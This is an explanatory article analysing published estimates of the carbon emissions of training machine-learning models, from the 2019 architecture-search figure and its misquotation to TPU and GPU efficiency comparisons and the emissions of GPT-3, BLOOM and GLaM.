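A saving of 20 tonnes is still six times the emissions of the main search. But it is less than the 29 tonnes emitted by the whole project, including the tests, so Meena alone might not have offset the project's emissions.

These ratios also come from models with 130 to 210 million parameters, and Meena was more than 12 times as large. In tests by So and colleagues, the new design's advantage in translation quality shrank as networks grew, from 0.7 BLEU points at 7 million parameters to 0.2 at about 220 million. They thought better tuning would help, and a deeper version of the network did widen the gap somewhat. Still, these results are weak support for assuming a fixed percentage saving for a large chatbot.

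The argument also assumes that Google would have trained an ordinary Transformer for longer to reach the same quality. Developers often decide in advance how much computing to use, and a more efficient design then gives them a better model for the same emissions. Meena trained on 1,024 chips for 30 days, which looks more like a run with a fixed budget than one that stopped at a quality target. Patterson and colleagues note in a footnote that if training becomes cheaper, more people may do it and total energy use may rise. They consider that outcome better than continuing to use inefficient models.

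In their 2022 article, Patterson and colleagues claim more generally that a search is a net gain for the environment if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". Whether this is true depends on the size of the model. The main search used about 7,500 kilowatt-hours, and the Evolved Transformer saves 10 kilowatt-hours each time someone trains the translation model on TPU v2 chips, so it would take about 750 such runs to save as much energy as the search used. For a model the size of Meena, one run could be enough.

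Patterson and colleagues reply that people reuse open-source designs hundreds or thousands of times. Their 2021 paper gives the example of a family of image-recognition networks, also found by automated search, with code that had been copied more than 4,000 times on the software site GitHub. This is only weak evidence of energy saved, because copying code is not the same as training a model. However, the calculation for Meena covers only training. If the new design also uses less energy for each query, a popular service could save far more energy answering queries than was saved in training.

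Later searches have produced larger improvements for the energy they used. The 2021 search that produced Primer, another improved Transformer, used 6.2 megawatt-hours, slightly less than the 2018 search. Primer trained 4.2 times as fast as the original Transformer, compared with about 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer.

*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a search method that does not train thousands of separate candidates. The method needed about 874 times fewer training steps than the evolutionary search and ran on eight V100 GPUs, and its design did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three out of four runs. So and colleagues had considered methods of this type in 2019 but rejected them, partly because the methods needed too much memory for networks of this size. The 2021 result therefore does not show that Google wasted energy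 in 2018. But because a much smaller search can now find a design of similar quality, the savings from a better design are no longer a good argument for a search as large as Google's.

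## How the search figure came to stand for training one model

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues complained that the popular press had presented the emissions of the architecture search as those of training a single model. This mistake is separate from the 88-fold overestimate of the search's emissions, and it is larger. Even an accurate figure for the search would be hundreds of times too high for training the network it found.

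### From a tweet to a headline

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace the confusion to a tweet in which a co-author of the 2019 paper publicised the work and included the table comparing language models with cars. Many people shared the tweet, and news outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes covered the story. Strubell co-wrote both papers, so this account is close to first-hand. She and her 2025 co-authors add that the 2019 paper was written for specialists, who had the background to understand what the estimate covered. People who saw the table on social media often lacked that background.

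Karen Hao's June 2019 article in MIT Technology Review, *Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon*, was more accurate than its headline. In several paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon*, Hao named architecture search as the reason for the high figure and reported that without it the highest-emitting model, BERT, came to about 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms). But she also described the search as "a tuning process" that developers add to improve a model's final accuracy. Although the search came before training and produced only a design, a reader could easily conclude from this description that any model might go through it at the end of training.

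An early example appears in the comments under the Slashdot post, where a reader who thought the concern overblown applied the search figure to every model. The reader guessed that researchers produce up to 200 publishable models a year, multiplied that by five cars and got 1,000 cars. Using the 2019 estimate for BERT, the largest single run in the table, 200 models would emit about 130 tonnes, or a little more than two car lifetimes.

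Later articles often left out the search. In 2020, Kim Martineau of MIT wrote that training "a large deep-learning model" produces 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. That December, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation gave the emissions of five cars as an estimate for "training an AI model". Science News Explores' *Training AI to be really smart poses risks to climate* attributed the 626,000 pounds to developing the Transformer and added that only the largest and most complex models use so much energy, but the networks in the search were small even by 2019 standards. In December 2023, Fortune still gave 284 tonnes for "a single AI model", in an article that called worries about AI's emissions a "doomer narrative".

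### From the press into research papers

Researchers made the same mistake. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) listed models that had needed more and more machines for longer and longer. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained on two GPUs for five to six days, and Noisy Student, from 2019, trained on about 1,000 TPUs for six days. The paper gave the Evolved Transformer as "another extreme example" and said it had used more than 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars to run.

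Those numbers match the GPU row for the search in the 2019 table, which gives 2.2 million GPU-hours and up to $3.2 million. Both figures are hypothetical, because Google ran the search on TPUs, and training the finished network took far less computing. Thompson and colleagues included this hypothetical search in a list of real training runs, even though they knew what an architecture search was, since they discuss how much computing one requires later in the same paper.

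In their 2022 article, Patterson and colleagues report that one training run of the medium-sized Evolved Transformer, which matches Transformer (Big) in quality, takes 120 TPU-hours and costs about $40 on Google's cloud service.

They attribute the mistake to two works by Thompson's group, the 2020 paper and a magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021). They are right about the paper but not about the article, which never mentions the Evolved Transformer and uses the work of Strubell and colleagues only to convert amounts of computing into dollars and carbon.

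Patterson and colleagues also include a 2021 review of computing's climate impact, by Charlotte Freitag and others, among the sources of "faulty estimates commonly cited", but they do not name it when they describe the confusion between searching and training.

The evidence that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a widely read 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, misquoted the estimate is weaker still. Patterson and colleagues mention it only as one of more than 1,250 papers that cite Strubell and colleagues for the carbon impact of machine learning. Many of those papers may have used the 2019 results correctly, so the count measures the estimate's influence, not how many people misread it.

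### Where the factor of 120,000 comes from

Patterson and colleagues put the combined error at a factor of 120,000. They compare the 284,019 kilograms that people quoted with 2.4 kilograms for actually training the medium Evolved Transformer. The factor is the product of two others:

284,019 kg ÷ 3,223 kg = 88 (estimated search ÷ actual search)

3,223 kg ÷ 2.4 kg ≈ 1,347 (actual search ÷ one training run)

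88 × 1,347 ≈ 119,000

The unrounded figure for the training run is slightly below 2.4 kilograms, which is why the second line gives 1,347 and not 1,343. The 2021 paper contains the inputs for that run. Eight TPU v2 chips trained the network in 0.62 days, at an average of 227 watts per chip, in Google's data centre in Iowa:

8 × 0.62 × 24 h = 119 chip-hours

119 h × 227 W × 1.11 = 30 kWh

30 kWh × 0.080 kg/kWh = 2.4 kg

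The carbon intensity in the last line includes a credit for Google's hourly matched wind power. Without it, at the Iowa grid's 0.478 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the run emitted 14.3 kilograms, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 120,000 to about 20,000.

The credit also inflates the factor of 1,347 between the search's emissions and the training run's. The search used only about 250 times as much electricity, 7,466 kilowatt-hours against 30. The emissions ratio is higher because the training run is credited with Iowa's wind power, while the search ran in Georgia, where hourly matching made no difference to the carbon intensity. With each job counted at its local grid's average carbon intensity, the search emitted 225 times as much as the training run.

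There is a reasonable case for the credit. Patterson and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that Google can't guarantee its computers use the particular electricity it paid for, because nobody can label electrons, but they think the overall effect is the same. However, the 284 tonnes include no such credit, so comparing them with a credited figure makes the mistake look six times worse than it was.

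This is hard to notice because the 2022 article uses "gross" for what the 2021 paper called "net". In the 2021 paper, gross emissions are those of the local grid and net emissions are those after hourly matching, so 14.3 kilograms is gross and 2.4 is net. In the 2022 article, Patterson and colleagues define gross emissions as those "before any compensating actions", which sounds like the 2021 definition. But according to the caption to their main chart, its gross figures reflect hourly matching and leave out only Google's annual renewable-energy credits. The 2022 article's claim that published estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too high also depends on hourly matching, because on the grid average the upper end would be about 20,000.

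The factor of 120,000 can also be split in another way, using the 2019 paper's own estimate for one run of Transformer (Big). This version is new arithmetic:

| Change | From (kg) | To (kg) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 estimate for the search → the 2019 estimate for one run of Transformer (Big) | 284,019 | 87 | 3,260 |
| → One run of the Evolved Transformer on Google's chips in Iowa, at the grid average | 87 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
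| → The same run with hourly matched wind power | 14.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the gap is in the first row, and closing it requires no information from Google because both figures are in the 2019 table. This version omits the factor of 88 because an error in estimating the search's emissions is irrelevant to what a training run emits.

### The reply in 2025

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Strubell and her co-authors agree that people misused the number. They say it is misleading to use it as the footprint of training AI models in general, and point out that the 2019 paper included a training run that emitted only 26 pounds (12 kilograms).

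Their main reply is that 284 tonnes is no longer too high for the models people have in mind. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma 2 family of open language models, over four times as much. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3.1 family, which is 40 times the 284 tonnes, or about 200 of the 2019 paper's car lifetimes. Both are the developers' own estimates, so critics can't attribute them to outsiders who lacked data.

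Each of these totals covers several models, but the five-car claim was about one. The largest Llama 3.1 model accounts for 8,930 tonnes, 31 times the 284 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues also overstate when they write that recent reports for language models "typically" exceed the five-car figure. Their appendix lists 11 examples, from 0.3 to 8,930 tonnes, and only four, all very large models, are above 284 tonnes. The reply therefore holds for the biggest models of the past few years but not for language models in general, and it does not support 284 tonnes as an estimate for Google's search.

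They also compare the search with pre-training, the long first stage in which a developer trains a general language model that others then adapt. The comparison is fair in that both are expensive jobs that few organisations do and many people benefit from. It doesn't hold for what the jobs produce, because pre-training produces a working model, while anyone who wants to use the result of a search still has to train it.

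To see how often journalists repeat dubious figures, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles, published up to 11 April 2025, that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Nine repeated the claim that training a large language model emits as much carbon as five cars, while 53 reported that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search.

The nine articles do not show that the five-car claim is rare, because the search terms were about using ChatGPT, and many articles on that subject would not need to cover training. The error had also changed direction by then. Five car lifetimes was thousands of times too high for a translation model in 2019, but it is far too low for the largest language models of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 150,000 tonnes, more than 500 times the five-car figure.

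### The forecast of a model that emits as much as New York City

Patterson and colleagues opened their 2022 article by quoting a forecast from the magazine article by Thompson's group. Extrapolating recent progress on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition, Thompson and colleagues expected the best systems to misidentify only 5% of the images by 2025. They forecast that training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

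In theory, improving a statistical model's performance by a factor of *k* takes at least *k*² times as much data. Deep-learning models have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must grow along with the data. The computation depends on the product of the two, so it grows by at least *k*⁴. A tenfold improvement would take at least 10,000 times as much computation.

They then collected 1,058 research papers and found that practice was much worse than theory. On ImageNet, computation had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from the seventh power to almost the fourteenth.

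The forecast doesn't follow from the ninth power, though. Cutting the error rate from 11.5%, the best in 2020, to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement. The ninth power of 2.3 is about 1,800, but Thompson and colleagues projected 100,000 times as much computation. That implies an exponent of about 14, which they had found when they measured computation by the total capacity of the hardware used for training. The exponent of 9 came from counting the operations in a single pass through the network. With that exponent, the forecast would have been about half a day of New York's emissions.

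The shape of the curve matters even more. The 2020 paper has two versions of the forecast. Computation rises as a power of performance in one and exponentially in the other, and both fit the past data about equally well. For a 5% error, the power-law version gives 10¹⁰ pounds of CO2 (4.5 million tonnes) and the exponential version gives 10¹⁹ pounds. For a 1% error, even the power-law version gives 10²⁰ pounds, about nine times the mass of the Earth's atmosphere.

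Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to train such models. They wrote that researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on the problem, and that the numbers showed how large an improvement they would need. Gabriel Manso, a co-author, repeated the warning in a post by the Computing Community Consortium (2024), again stressing that it assumed nobody would act to prevent the outcome. He now equated a month of New York's emissions with training a model to an error of 3%, instead of the earlier 5%. On the original curve, with its exponent of 14, a 3% model would need about 1,300 times as much computation as a 5% model, so the forecast had already become far less severe.

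The weaker of Patterson and colleagues' two objections is that the forecast extrapolates from the faulty estimates of 2019. Most of the error in the 2019 estimate was in the number of GPU-hours for the search, and that error need not affect a conversion from computing to carbon. By their own figures, training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations and emitted 552 tonnes. At that rate, the 10²⁸ operations in the forecast would emit about 18 million tonnes, four times as much as Thompson and colleagues projected.

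The stronger objection is that hardware and algorithms keep improving, while the forecast assumed a future model would be trained on 2020 hardware. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of algorithmic improvement were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power.

No published estimate for a training run has come close to the forecast of 4.5 million tonnes. The estimate for Grok 4, 150,000 tonnes, is about a thirtieth of that. Grok 4 is a language model, so this is little evidence about the ImageNet curve, but Thompson and colleagues were right that developers would keep using more computing to improve performance. Grok 4's estimated emissions are about 270 times those of GPT-3, from five years earlier.

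### Google's forecast that emissions would plateau and shrink

Patterson and colleagues predicted the opposite in 2022. They expected the field's total training emissions to level off and then start falling by 2030. Their forecast also holds only if everyone adopts four practices, which they call the 4Ms: choosing efficient models, using chips designed for machine learning, running them in efficient cloud data centres and picking locations with clean electricity.

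As evidence, they calculated that between 2017 and 2021 the practices could cut the emissions from training a translation model to the original Transformer's quality by a factor of 747. Better models and chips together contributed a factor of 57, more efficient data centres a factor of 1.4 and cleaner electricity a factor of 9.

Some of these reductions can't be repeated. A PUE of 1.1 leaves almost nothing to gain, because the ratio can't go below 1. Moving to the cleanest location also works only once, and only while there is room. Patterson acknowledges that the greenest sites might fill up, but replies that demand for them will lead companies to build more. Reviewers of the 2021 paper had made a similar objection, that moving work to a green data centre merely pushes other work into dirtier ones. Patterson and colleagues answered that data centres have idle capacity, that companies can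 expand them and that Google's contracts finance new wind and solar farms. That answer depends on clean supply growing as fast as the demand for computing.

The other evidence was Google's own energy use. Machine learning accounted for between 10% and 15% of the company's total in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Patterson and colleagues concluded that its consumption was not "skyrocketing". But Google's total rose by 26%, from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so if machine learning's share stayed constant, its consumption also rose by 26%. The share could also have risen within the 10% to 15% range, and the growth could then have been much larger.

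The forecast mainly assumes that efficiency gains will keep up with developers' ambitions. The 747-fold reduction is for a model of constant quality, but developers have wanted better models. If training made up two-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2020, it used roughly 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours. On the average American grid, that would have emitted 260,000 to 400,000 tonnes. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 alone emitted about two-fifths to three-fifths as much.

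Total training emissions now depend heavily on a few very large models. Wang and colleagues' 2026 estimate for 5,227 popular open models was 60,000 tonnes altogether, less than half the figure for Grok 4. One model's emissions can't show what happened to the total, and the 2030 deadline has not arrived. For the total to plateau, the largest developers would have to stop scaling up, or their electricity would have to become clean faster than their consumption grows.

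It is also getting harder for outsiders to check emissions figures. Luccioni and colleagues reviewed 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022, the year of Google's forecast. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with too little information to estimate their emissions even indirectly.

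## The same translation model on GPUs and on TPUs

Efficient chips are one of the four practices behind Google's forecast that training emissions will shrink. The best evidence for them is a comparison in the 2021 paper, in which Patterson and colleagues trained Transformer (Big) and its equal in quality, the medium-sized Evolved Transformer, on two kinds of chip. Each job used eight chips, either Nvidia P100 GPUs or Google's TPU v2:

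| Model | Chip | Data centre | Speed per chip (trillion FLOPs/s) | Power per chip (W) | Days | Energy (kWh) | CO2e at grid average (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Big) | P100 | US average | 6.7 | 296 | 3.5 | 316 | 135.7 |
| Transformer (Big) | P100 | Google, Iowa | 6.7 | 296 | 3.5 | 221 | 105.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | P100 | Google, Iowa | 4.7 | 271 | 3.2 | 185 | 88.3 |
| Transformer (Big) | TPU v2 | Google, Iowa | 28.8 | 229 | 0.81 | 40 | 18.9 |
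| Evolved Transformer | TPU v2 | Google, Iowa | 24.0 | 227 | 0.62 | 30 | 14.3 |

The top two rows describe the same GPU run. Patterson and colleagues multiplied its energy by the average American PUE of 1.59 in one row and by the Iowa data centre's 1.11 in the other, which explains the whole difference between 316 and 221 kilowatt-hours. Switching from GPUs to TPUs, with the same model in the same building, cut the energy from 221 to 40 kilowatt-hours, a factor of 5.6.

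### Why the TPU used less energy

The TPU v2 ran Transformer (Big) 4.3 times as fast as the P100, and the P100 drew 1.3 times as much power, so the P100 used about 5.6 times as much energy for the same work.

Most of the work in training a Transformer is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Google built the TPU around this operation, as Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. The chip does this multiplication in grids of 128 by 128 cells, and in every clock cycle each cell can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Cells pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. This reduces fetches from main memory, which use far more energy than the arithmetic does.

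The TPU v2 also multiplies in a 16-bit format that Google designed for neural networks. The format covers as wide a range of values as the standard 32-bit one but keeps fewer digits, because Google found that range mattered more than precision. A GPU has many small processors that can handle a much wider variety of tasks, but it is less efficient at neural-network calculations.

The TPU is faster partly because its peak speed is higher, at 46 trillion FLOPs per second against 19 trillion for the P100. It also ran closer to its peak on Transformer (Big), reaching 63% of it, while the P100 reached 35% of its own.

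### The 57-fold and 747-fold reductions

Patterson and colleagues combined all the improvements into one figure. Training the Evolved Transformer on TPUs in Iowa emitted 57 times less than training Transformer (Big) on P100s in an average American data centre. The chip accounts for only part of this:

| Change | Energy (kWh) | CO2e (kg) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Big) on P100s, average US data centre | 316 | 135.7 | |
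| → Google's PUE | 221 | 95 | 1.4 |
| → TPU v2 | 40 | 17 | 5.6 |
| → Evolved Transformer | 30 | 13 | 1.3 |
| → Iowa's grid average instead of the US average | 30 | 14.3 | 0.9 |
| → Credit for hourly matched wind power | 30 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Without the credit for wind power, emissions are 135.7 kilograms on GPUs and 14.3 kilograms on TPUs, a factor of 9.5 instead of 57. The credit does not depend on the chip, since a P100 in the same building would receive it too.

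The 2022 article extends this calculation to 2021, which gives its 747-fold reduction in emissions. Patterson and colleagues replaced the Evolved Transformer with the faster Primer, and the TPU v2 with the TPU v4, which uses 13.7 times less energy than the P100. These changes and the better PUE cut energy use by a factor of 83. The remaining factor of 9 comes from cleaner electricity, and again includes hourly matching.

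The 2022 article also uses a higher baseline carbon intensity, 0.488 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for 2017 instead of the 0.429 in the 2021 paper. This is the main reason the Evolved Transformer's reduction is 65-fold in the 2022 article and 57-fold in the 2021 paper.

Calculating the 747-fold reduction without the credits requires the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplied the data centre, which the article does not give. A factor of 9 implies an intensity of about 0.054 after the credits. Patterson and colleagues name Iowa as Google's American location with the most carbon-free energy in 2020. If they used Iowa for this calculation, the reduction without the credits is about 84-fold, based on the grid average of 0.478. It would be larger on a cleaner grid.

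The 83-fold cut in energy does not depend on the accounting method, but it may combine results from different tasks. Primer came from a search for better language models, while the Evolved Transformer's advantage comes from translation.

### What the power figure includes

Google's figure of 296 watts per P100 covers the whole rack, while the 2019 paper's 189 watts covers only the GPU and its share of the CPU and memory. The two groups also ran different implementations of the model on servers with different CPUs, so including the rest of the rack may not explain the whole difference.

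The power figures for the two chips have to cover the same equipment. If the P100 had drawn 189 watts, the TPU's advantage on Transformer (Big) would be a factor of 3.5 instead of 5.6. Google's recalculation of the architecture search compared this 189 watts with a TPU figure for the whole rack, so the factor of 3.3 it attributed to the chip was probably too low.

The same problem affects estimates for newer GPUs. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Strubell, studied servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. They combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud company. An estimator who knows only the GPU-hours could choose among three power figures:

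| Basis | Power for eight GPUs (kW) | Power per GPU (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the GPUs alone | 5.6 | 700 |
| Highest average measured in training, whole server | 7.8 | 974 |
| Rated power of the whole server | 10.2 | 1,275 |

The GPUs' rating understates the server's power draw because it leaves out the CPUs, memory, networking and fans, while the server's own rating overstates it because the components never all draw their maximum at once. Even a stress test of the GPUs and CPUs reached only 8.4 kilowatts. In training, the power also dips repeatedly as GPUs wait for results from one another. Across the workloads that Newkirk and colleagues studied, the GPU rating was off by an average of 27% and the server rating by 37%.

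For a big training run, these errors can amount to thousands of tonnes. Newkirk and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical run of 20,000 H100s for 90 days in Iowa would emit 20,970 tonnes. Using the server's rated power would add 8,132 tonnes. Their own estimate may also be somewhat high, because they add 10% for power-conversion losses on top of a PUE of 1.1, and their definition of PUE already includes such losses.

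Many researchers measure power with a sensor built into the GPU. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensor to record H100 power ten times a second, and cites evidence that it is accurate to within about 5%. A larger problem is that the sensor covers only the GPU. *TokenJoule* (2026), a method for predicting the energy use of language models, is tested against the sum of these readings, which leaves out even the separate switch chips that connect the GPUs. That sum is adequate for testing predictions of GPU energy, but not for estimating carbon emissions.

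### Peak speed and measured speed

A buyer who compared chips by their specifications would have chosen the GPU. The V100, Nvidia's successor to the P100, has a higher peak speed per rated watt than Google's TPU v3. In the measurements that Patterson and colleagues collected in 2021, the TPU was ahead:

| | V100 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion FLOPs/s) | 125 | 123 |
| Rated power (W) | 300 | 450 |
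| **Peak speed per rated watt (billion FLOPs/s)** | **417** | **273** |
| Measured speed (trillion FLOPs/s) | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| Measured power (W) | 330 | 283 |
| **Measured speed per measured watt (billion FLOPs/s)** | **75** | **150** |

The V100's rated speed per watt is 1.5 times the TPU v3's, but the TPU v3's measured speed per watt was twice the V100's. Speed and power contributed about equally to the reversal. The V100 reached 20% of its peak speed and drew 10% more than its rated power, while the TPU reached 35% of its peak speed and drew 37% less than its rated power.

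Patterson and colleagues attribute the difference in power to how the chips work. A GPU adjusts its voltage and clock speed as it runs and can speed up when it has power to spare, so its average power draw stays close to its rating. The TPU v2 and v3 can't do this, so their rating has to allow for the worst case, which ordinary training rarely approaches.

The two chips were running different models, which weakens the measured comparison but not the comparison of specifications. The V100 figures come from OpenAI's training of GPT-3, and the TPU figures are averages over four Google models. GPT-3 was also a much larger job, possibly on 10,000 GPUs, whereas the Google models ran on 512 or 1,024 chips. Large jobs tend to lose more time to communication between chips, so some of the V100's low speed may come from the size of the job and the software rather than the chip.

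### Whether the P100 was a fair choice

The V100 would have been a closer match for the TPU v2 than the P100 was. Google deployed the TPU v2 in 2017. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the V100 came out that year and that Nvidia had optimised it for machine learning, while the P100 was a 2016 chip optimised for graphics. Their 2021 paper had called the P100 a contemporary of the TPU v2.

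There was good reason to use the P100, since Strubell and colleagues had based their 2019 estimates on it. It is also a suitable baseline for estimating how much an ordinary user of older GPUs could save by switching to newer hardware, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether TPUs are more efficient than GPUs.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of the V100 with the TPU v2 on Transformer (Big). The V100 averaged 325 watts across Transformer (Big) and GPT-3 and drew 330 on GPT-3, so it must have drawn about 320 on Transformer (Big). Its speed has to be assumed, because the table comparing the two translation models has no V100 column. If the V100 ran at its GPT-3 speed of 24.6 trillion FLOPs per second, the TPU would be 1.6 times as efficient, compared with 5.6 times as efficient as the P100. If the V100 reached 35% of its peak speed, as the P100 did on this model, it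 would be about 10% more efficient than the TPU.

Most of the factor of 5.6 may therefore come from comparing a chip designed for neural networks with one that was not. Patterson and colleagues came close to this view in 2022, when they listed the V100 and its successor, the A100, alongside TPUs among chips optimised for machine learning. They said that such chips improve performance per watt by a factor of 2 to 5.

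Using the P100 as the baseline also inflates the 747-fold reduction. If the V100 ran Transformer (Big) at the speed it reached when training GPT-3, using the V100 as the baseline would lower the 83-fold cut in energy to about 24-fold.

### FLOPs as a stand-in for energy

Like Strubell and colleagues, Roy Schwartz and others proposed counting operations. Their 2020 article, *Green AI*, recommended FLOPs because energy and emissions can be hard to measure. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues replied that FLOPs are "not a good metric" because time and energy may be unrelated to them.

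In measurements from 2021, the same 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs took 221 kilowatt-hours on P100 GPUs and 40 on TPUs. Energy use isn't always proportional to FLOPs on a single type of chip either. The Evolved Transformer needs 36% fewer operations than Transformer (Big), but it saved only about 25% of the energy on TPUs and 16% on P100s, because both chips performed fewer operations per second when running it.

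Four years later, Patterson and other Google researchers published *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu et al., 2025), which defines compute carbon intensity as the CO2e emitted per 10¹⁸ FLOPs, including a share of the emissions from manufacturing. They calculated it from the measured power and operation counts of Google's TPUs in everyday use, so it includes the energy for memory access and idle time, which a plain FLOP count ignores. Multiplying it by a model's training FLOPs gives a rough estimate of the emissions from training. For GPT-3, the estimate is 107 tonnes on the TPU v4 and 89 on the newer v5p, after crediting Google's clean-energy purchases.

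Schneider and colleagues tested the measure by running the same two fine-tuning jobs on the TPU v5e and its successor, the v6e. In the first job, the measure worked well: emissions were 41% lower per FLOP on the v6e and 39% lower per training step. In the second, they were 43% lower per FLOP but only 27% lower per step. Each step did the same work on both chips, so Google's counters must have recorded about 29% more operations per step on the v6e. The per-FLOP figure therefore overstated the newer chip's improvement on the second job.

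The unfamiliar unit also leads to mistakes. Jouppi and colleagues multiply 265 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs by GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs and report about 83 million metric tons, but the correct answer is 83 metric tons. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* gives a figure of 2,400 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs for Nvidia's A100, which would make it several times worse than any TPU. The paper's own inputs, 5.4 grams an hour and 624 trillion FLOPs per second, give 2.4 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

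FLOPs are more useful for predicting the power of one type of server. Newkirk and colleagues used the number of operations per server in each training step to predict energy use to within about 11%, given the length of the run. This is easier because power varies little between jobs. Across their nine workloads, average power differed by a factor of only 1.7, although the operations per server differed by a factor of 17 million. Energy therefore depends mostly on how long the job takes, which can't be calculated from a FLOP count without the speed.

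### TPUs and GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Schneider and colleagues also published electricity use per operation, which does not depend on how Google accounts for clean energy. The figures cover the host server and cooling, but leave out the rack and network equipment that Google had included in 2021. The last column below is new arithmetic from their power and energy figures:

| TPU | First used | Energy per 10¹⁸ FLOPs (kWh) | Average speed as a share of peak |
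|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 2.53 | 13% |
| v4 | 2020 | 1.93 | 17% |
| v5e | 2023 | 2.16 | 11% |
| v5p | 2023 | 1.65 | 22% |
| v6e | 2024 | 0.86 | 11% |

The shares in the last column are low partly because the averages include idle time, when a machine still draws about 60% of its average power. The averages also cover both training and inference. The old TPU v2 used about 2.5 kilowatt-hours per 10¹⁸ FLOPs on Transformer (Big), only slightly more than the v4's average here. By the 2022 article's figures, a v4 busy with translation training would use about 1 kilowatt-hour for the same number of FLOPs, 2.4 times less than the v2.

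Keeping chips busy can cut emissions as much as switching to a new chip design. In *AI infrastructure efficiency*, Huang and Patterson (2026) report that emissions per FLOP on the same chip, the v5e, fell by 43% between October 2024 and January 2026, which they attribute to a 72% rise in average utilisation.

They also report that Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, emits 3.7 times less per FLOP than the v5p. The difference is larger in the chips' specifications, where Ironwood has 5.6 times the v5p's peak speed per rated watt. Jouppi and colleagues report a 30-fold improvement in this specification from the TPU v2 to Ironwood, but about half of it comes from counting 8-bit operations for Ironwood and 16-bit ones for the v2. An 8-bit operation uses less energy because it handles less precise numbers.

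Between Google's 2025 and 2026 results, the v5p's total emissions per 10¹⁸ FLOPs fell from 283 to 265 grams with credit for clean-energy purchases. Without that credit, its operational emissions rose from 605 to 712 grams at the grid average. The results use carbon intensities from different years, so the rise could come from the grids, from how Google used the chips, or from both.

Rated power is an especially poor guide for outsiders estimating how much power TPUs use. Schneider and colleagues found that it was two to six times the average power the chips actually drew. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services that estimates their energy use from rated power, lists 350 watts for the v6e. The average across Google's v6e chips was 153 watts, excluding the host server, but a busy v6e and its share of the host drew 395 watts in one of Google's fine-tuning tests.

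A rough calculation suggests that the H100 and the v6e use similar amounts of energy per FLOP. The H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second. In a GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers, Newkirk and colleagues found an average of 959 watts per GPU, including the server. With a typical utilisation of 30 to 50% and a PUE of 1.1, an H100 would use 0.6 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours per 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The v6e's average of 0.86 falls within that range even though it includes idle time, so the v6e may be more efficient when both chips are equally busy. Ironwood would use less than either, at roughly half a kilowatt-hour, but it is newer than the H100 and more comparable to Nvidia's B200, which is rated at 1,000 watts against the H100's 700.

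*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* describes a 2026 test that fine-tuned an open Google model in 3.34 hours on four v5p TPUs and in 5.39 hours on two H100 GPUs. The TPUs cost less than half as much but used more chip-hours (13.4, against 10.8 for the GPUs), so they saved electricity only if each drew less than about four-fifths as much power as an H100. At Google's average of 544 watts for a v5p with its share of the server, and 974 watts for a busy H100, the TPUs would have used about 30% less electricity. The real saving was probably smaller, because the TPU average includes idle time.

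## GPT-3, BLOOM and GLaM, large models with very different emissions

Both the chips and the electricity grid differed between three large language models from the early 2020s, whose published emissions range from 25 to 552 tonnes for the final training run:

| | GPT-3 | BLOOM | GLaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | BigScience, a research collaboration | Google |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion | 1.2 trillion |
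| Parameters active per token | 175 billion | 176 billion | 97 billion |
| Chip | V100 | A100 | TPU v4 |
| Location | A Microsoft data centre | France | Oklahoma |
| Energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 433 | 456 |
| Carbon intensity (t/MWh) | 0.429 | 0.057 | 0.088 |
| CO2e (t) | 552 | 24.7 | 40.2 |

Most of this spread is real. The ratio between two models splits into a ratio of energy and a ratio of carbon intensity:

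GPT-3 ÷ GLaM: 2.8 (energy) × 4.9 (carbon intensity) ≈ 14

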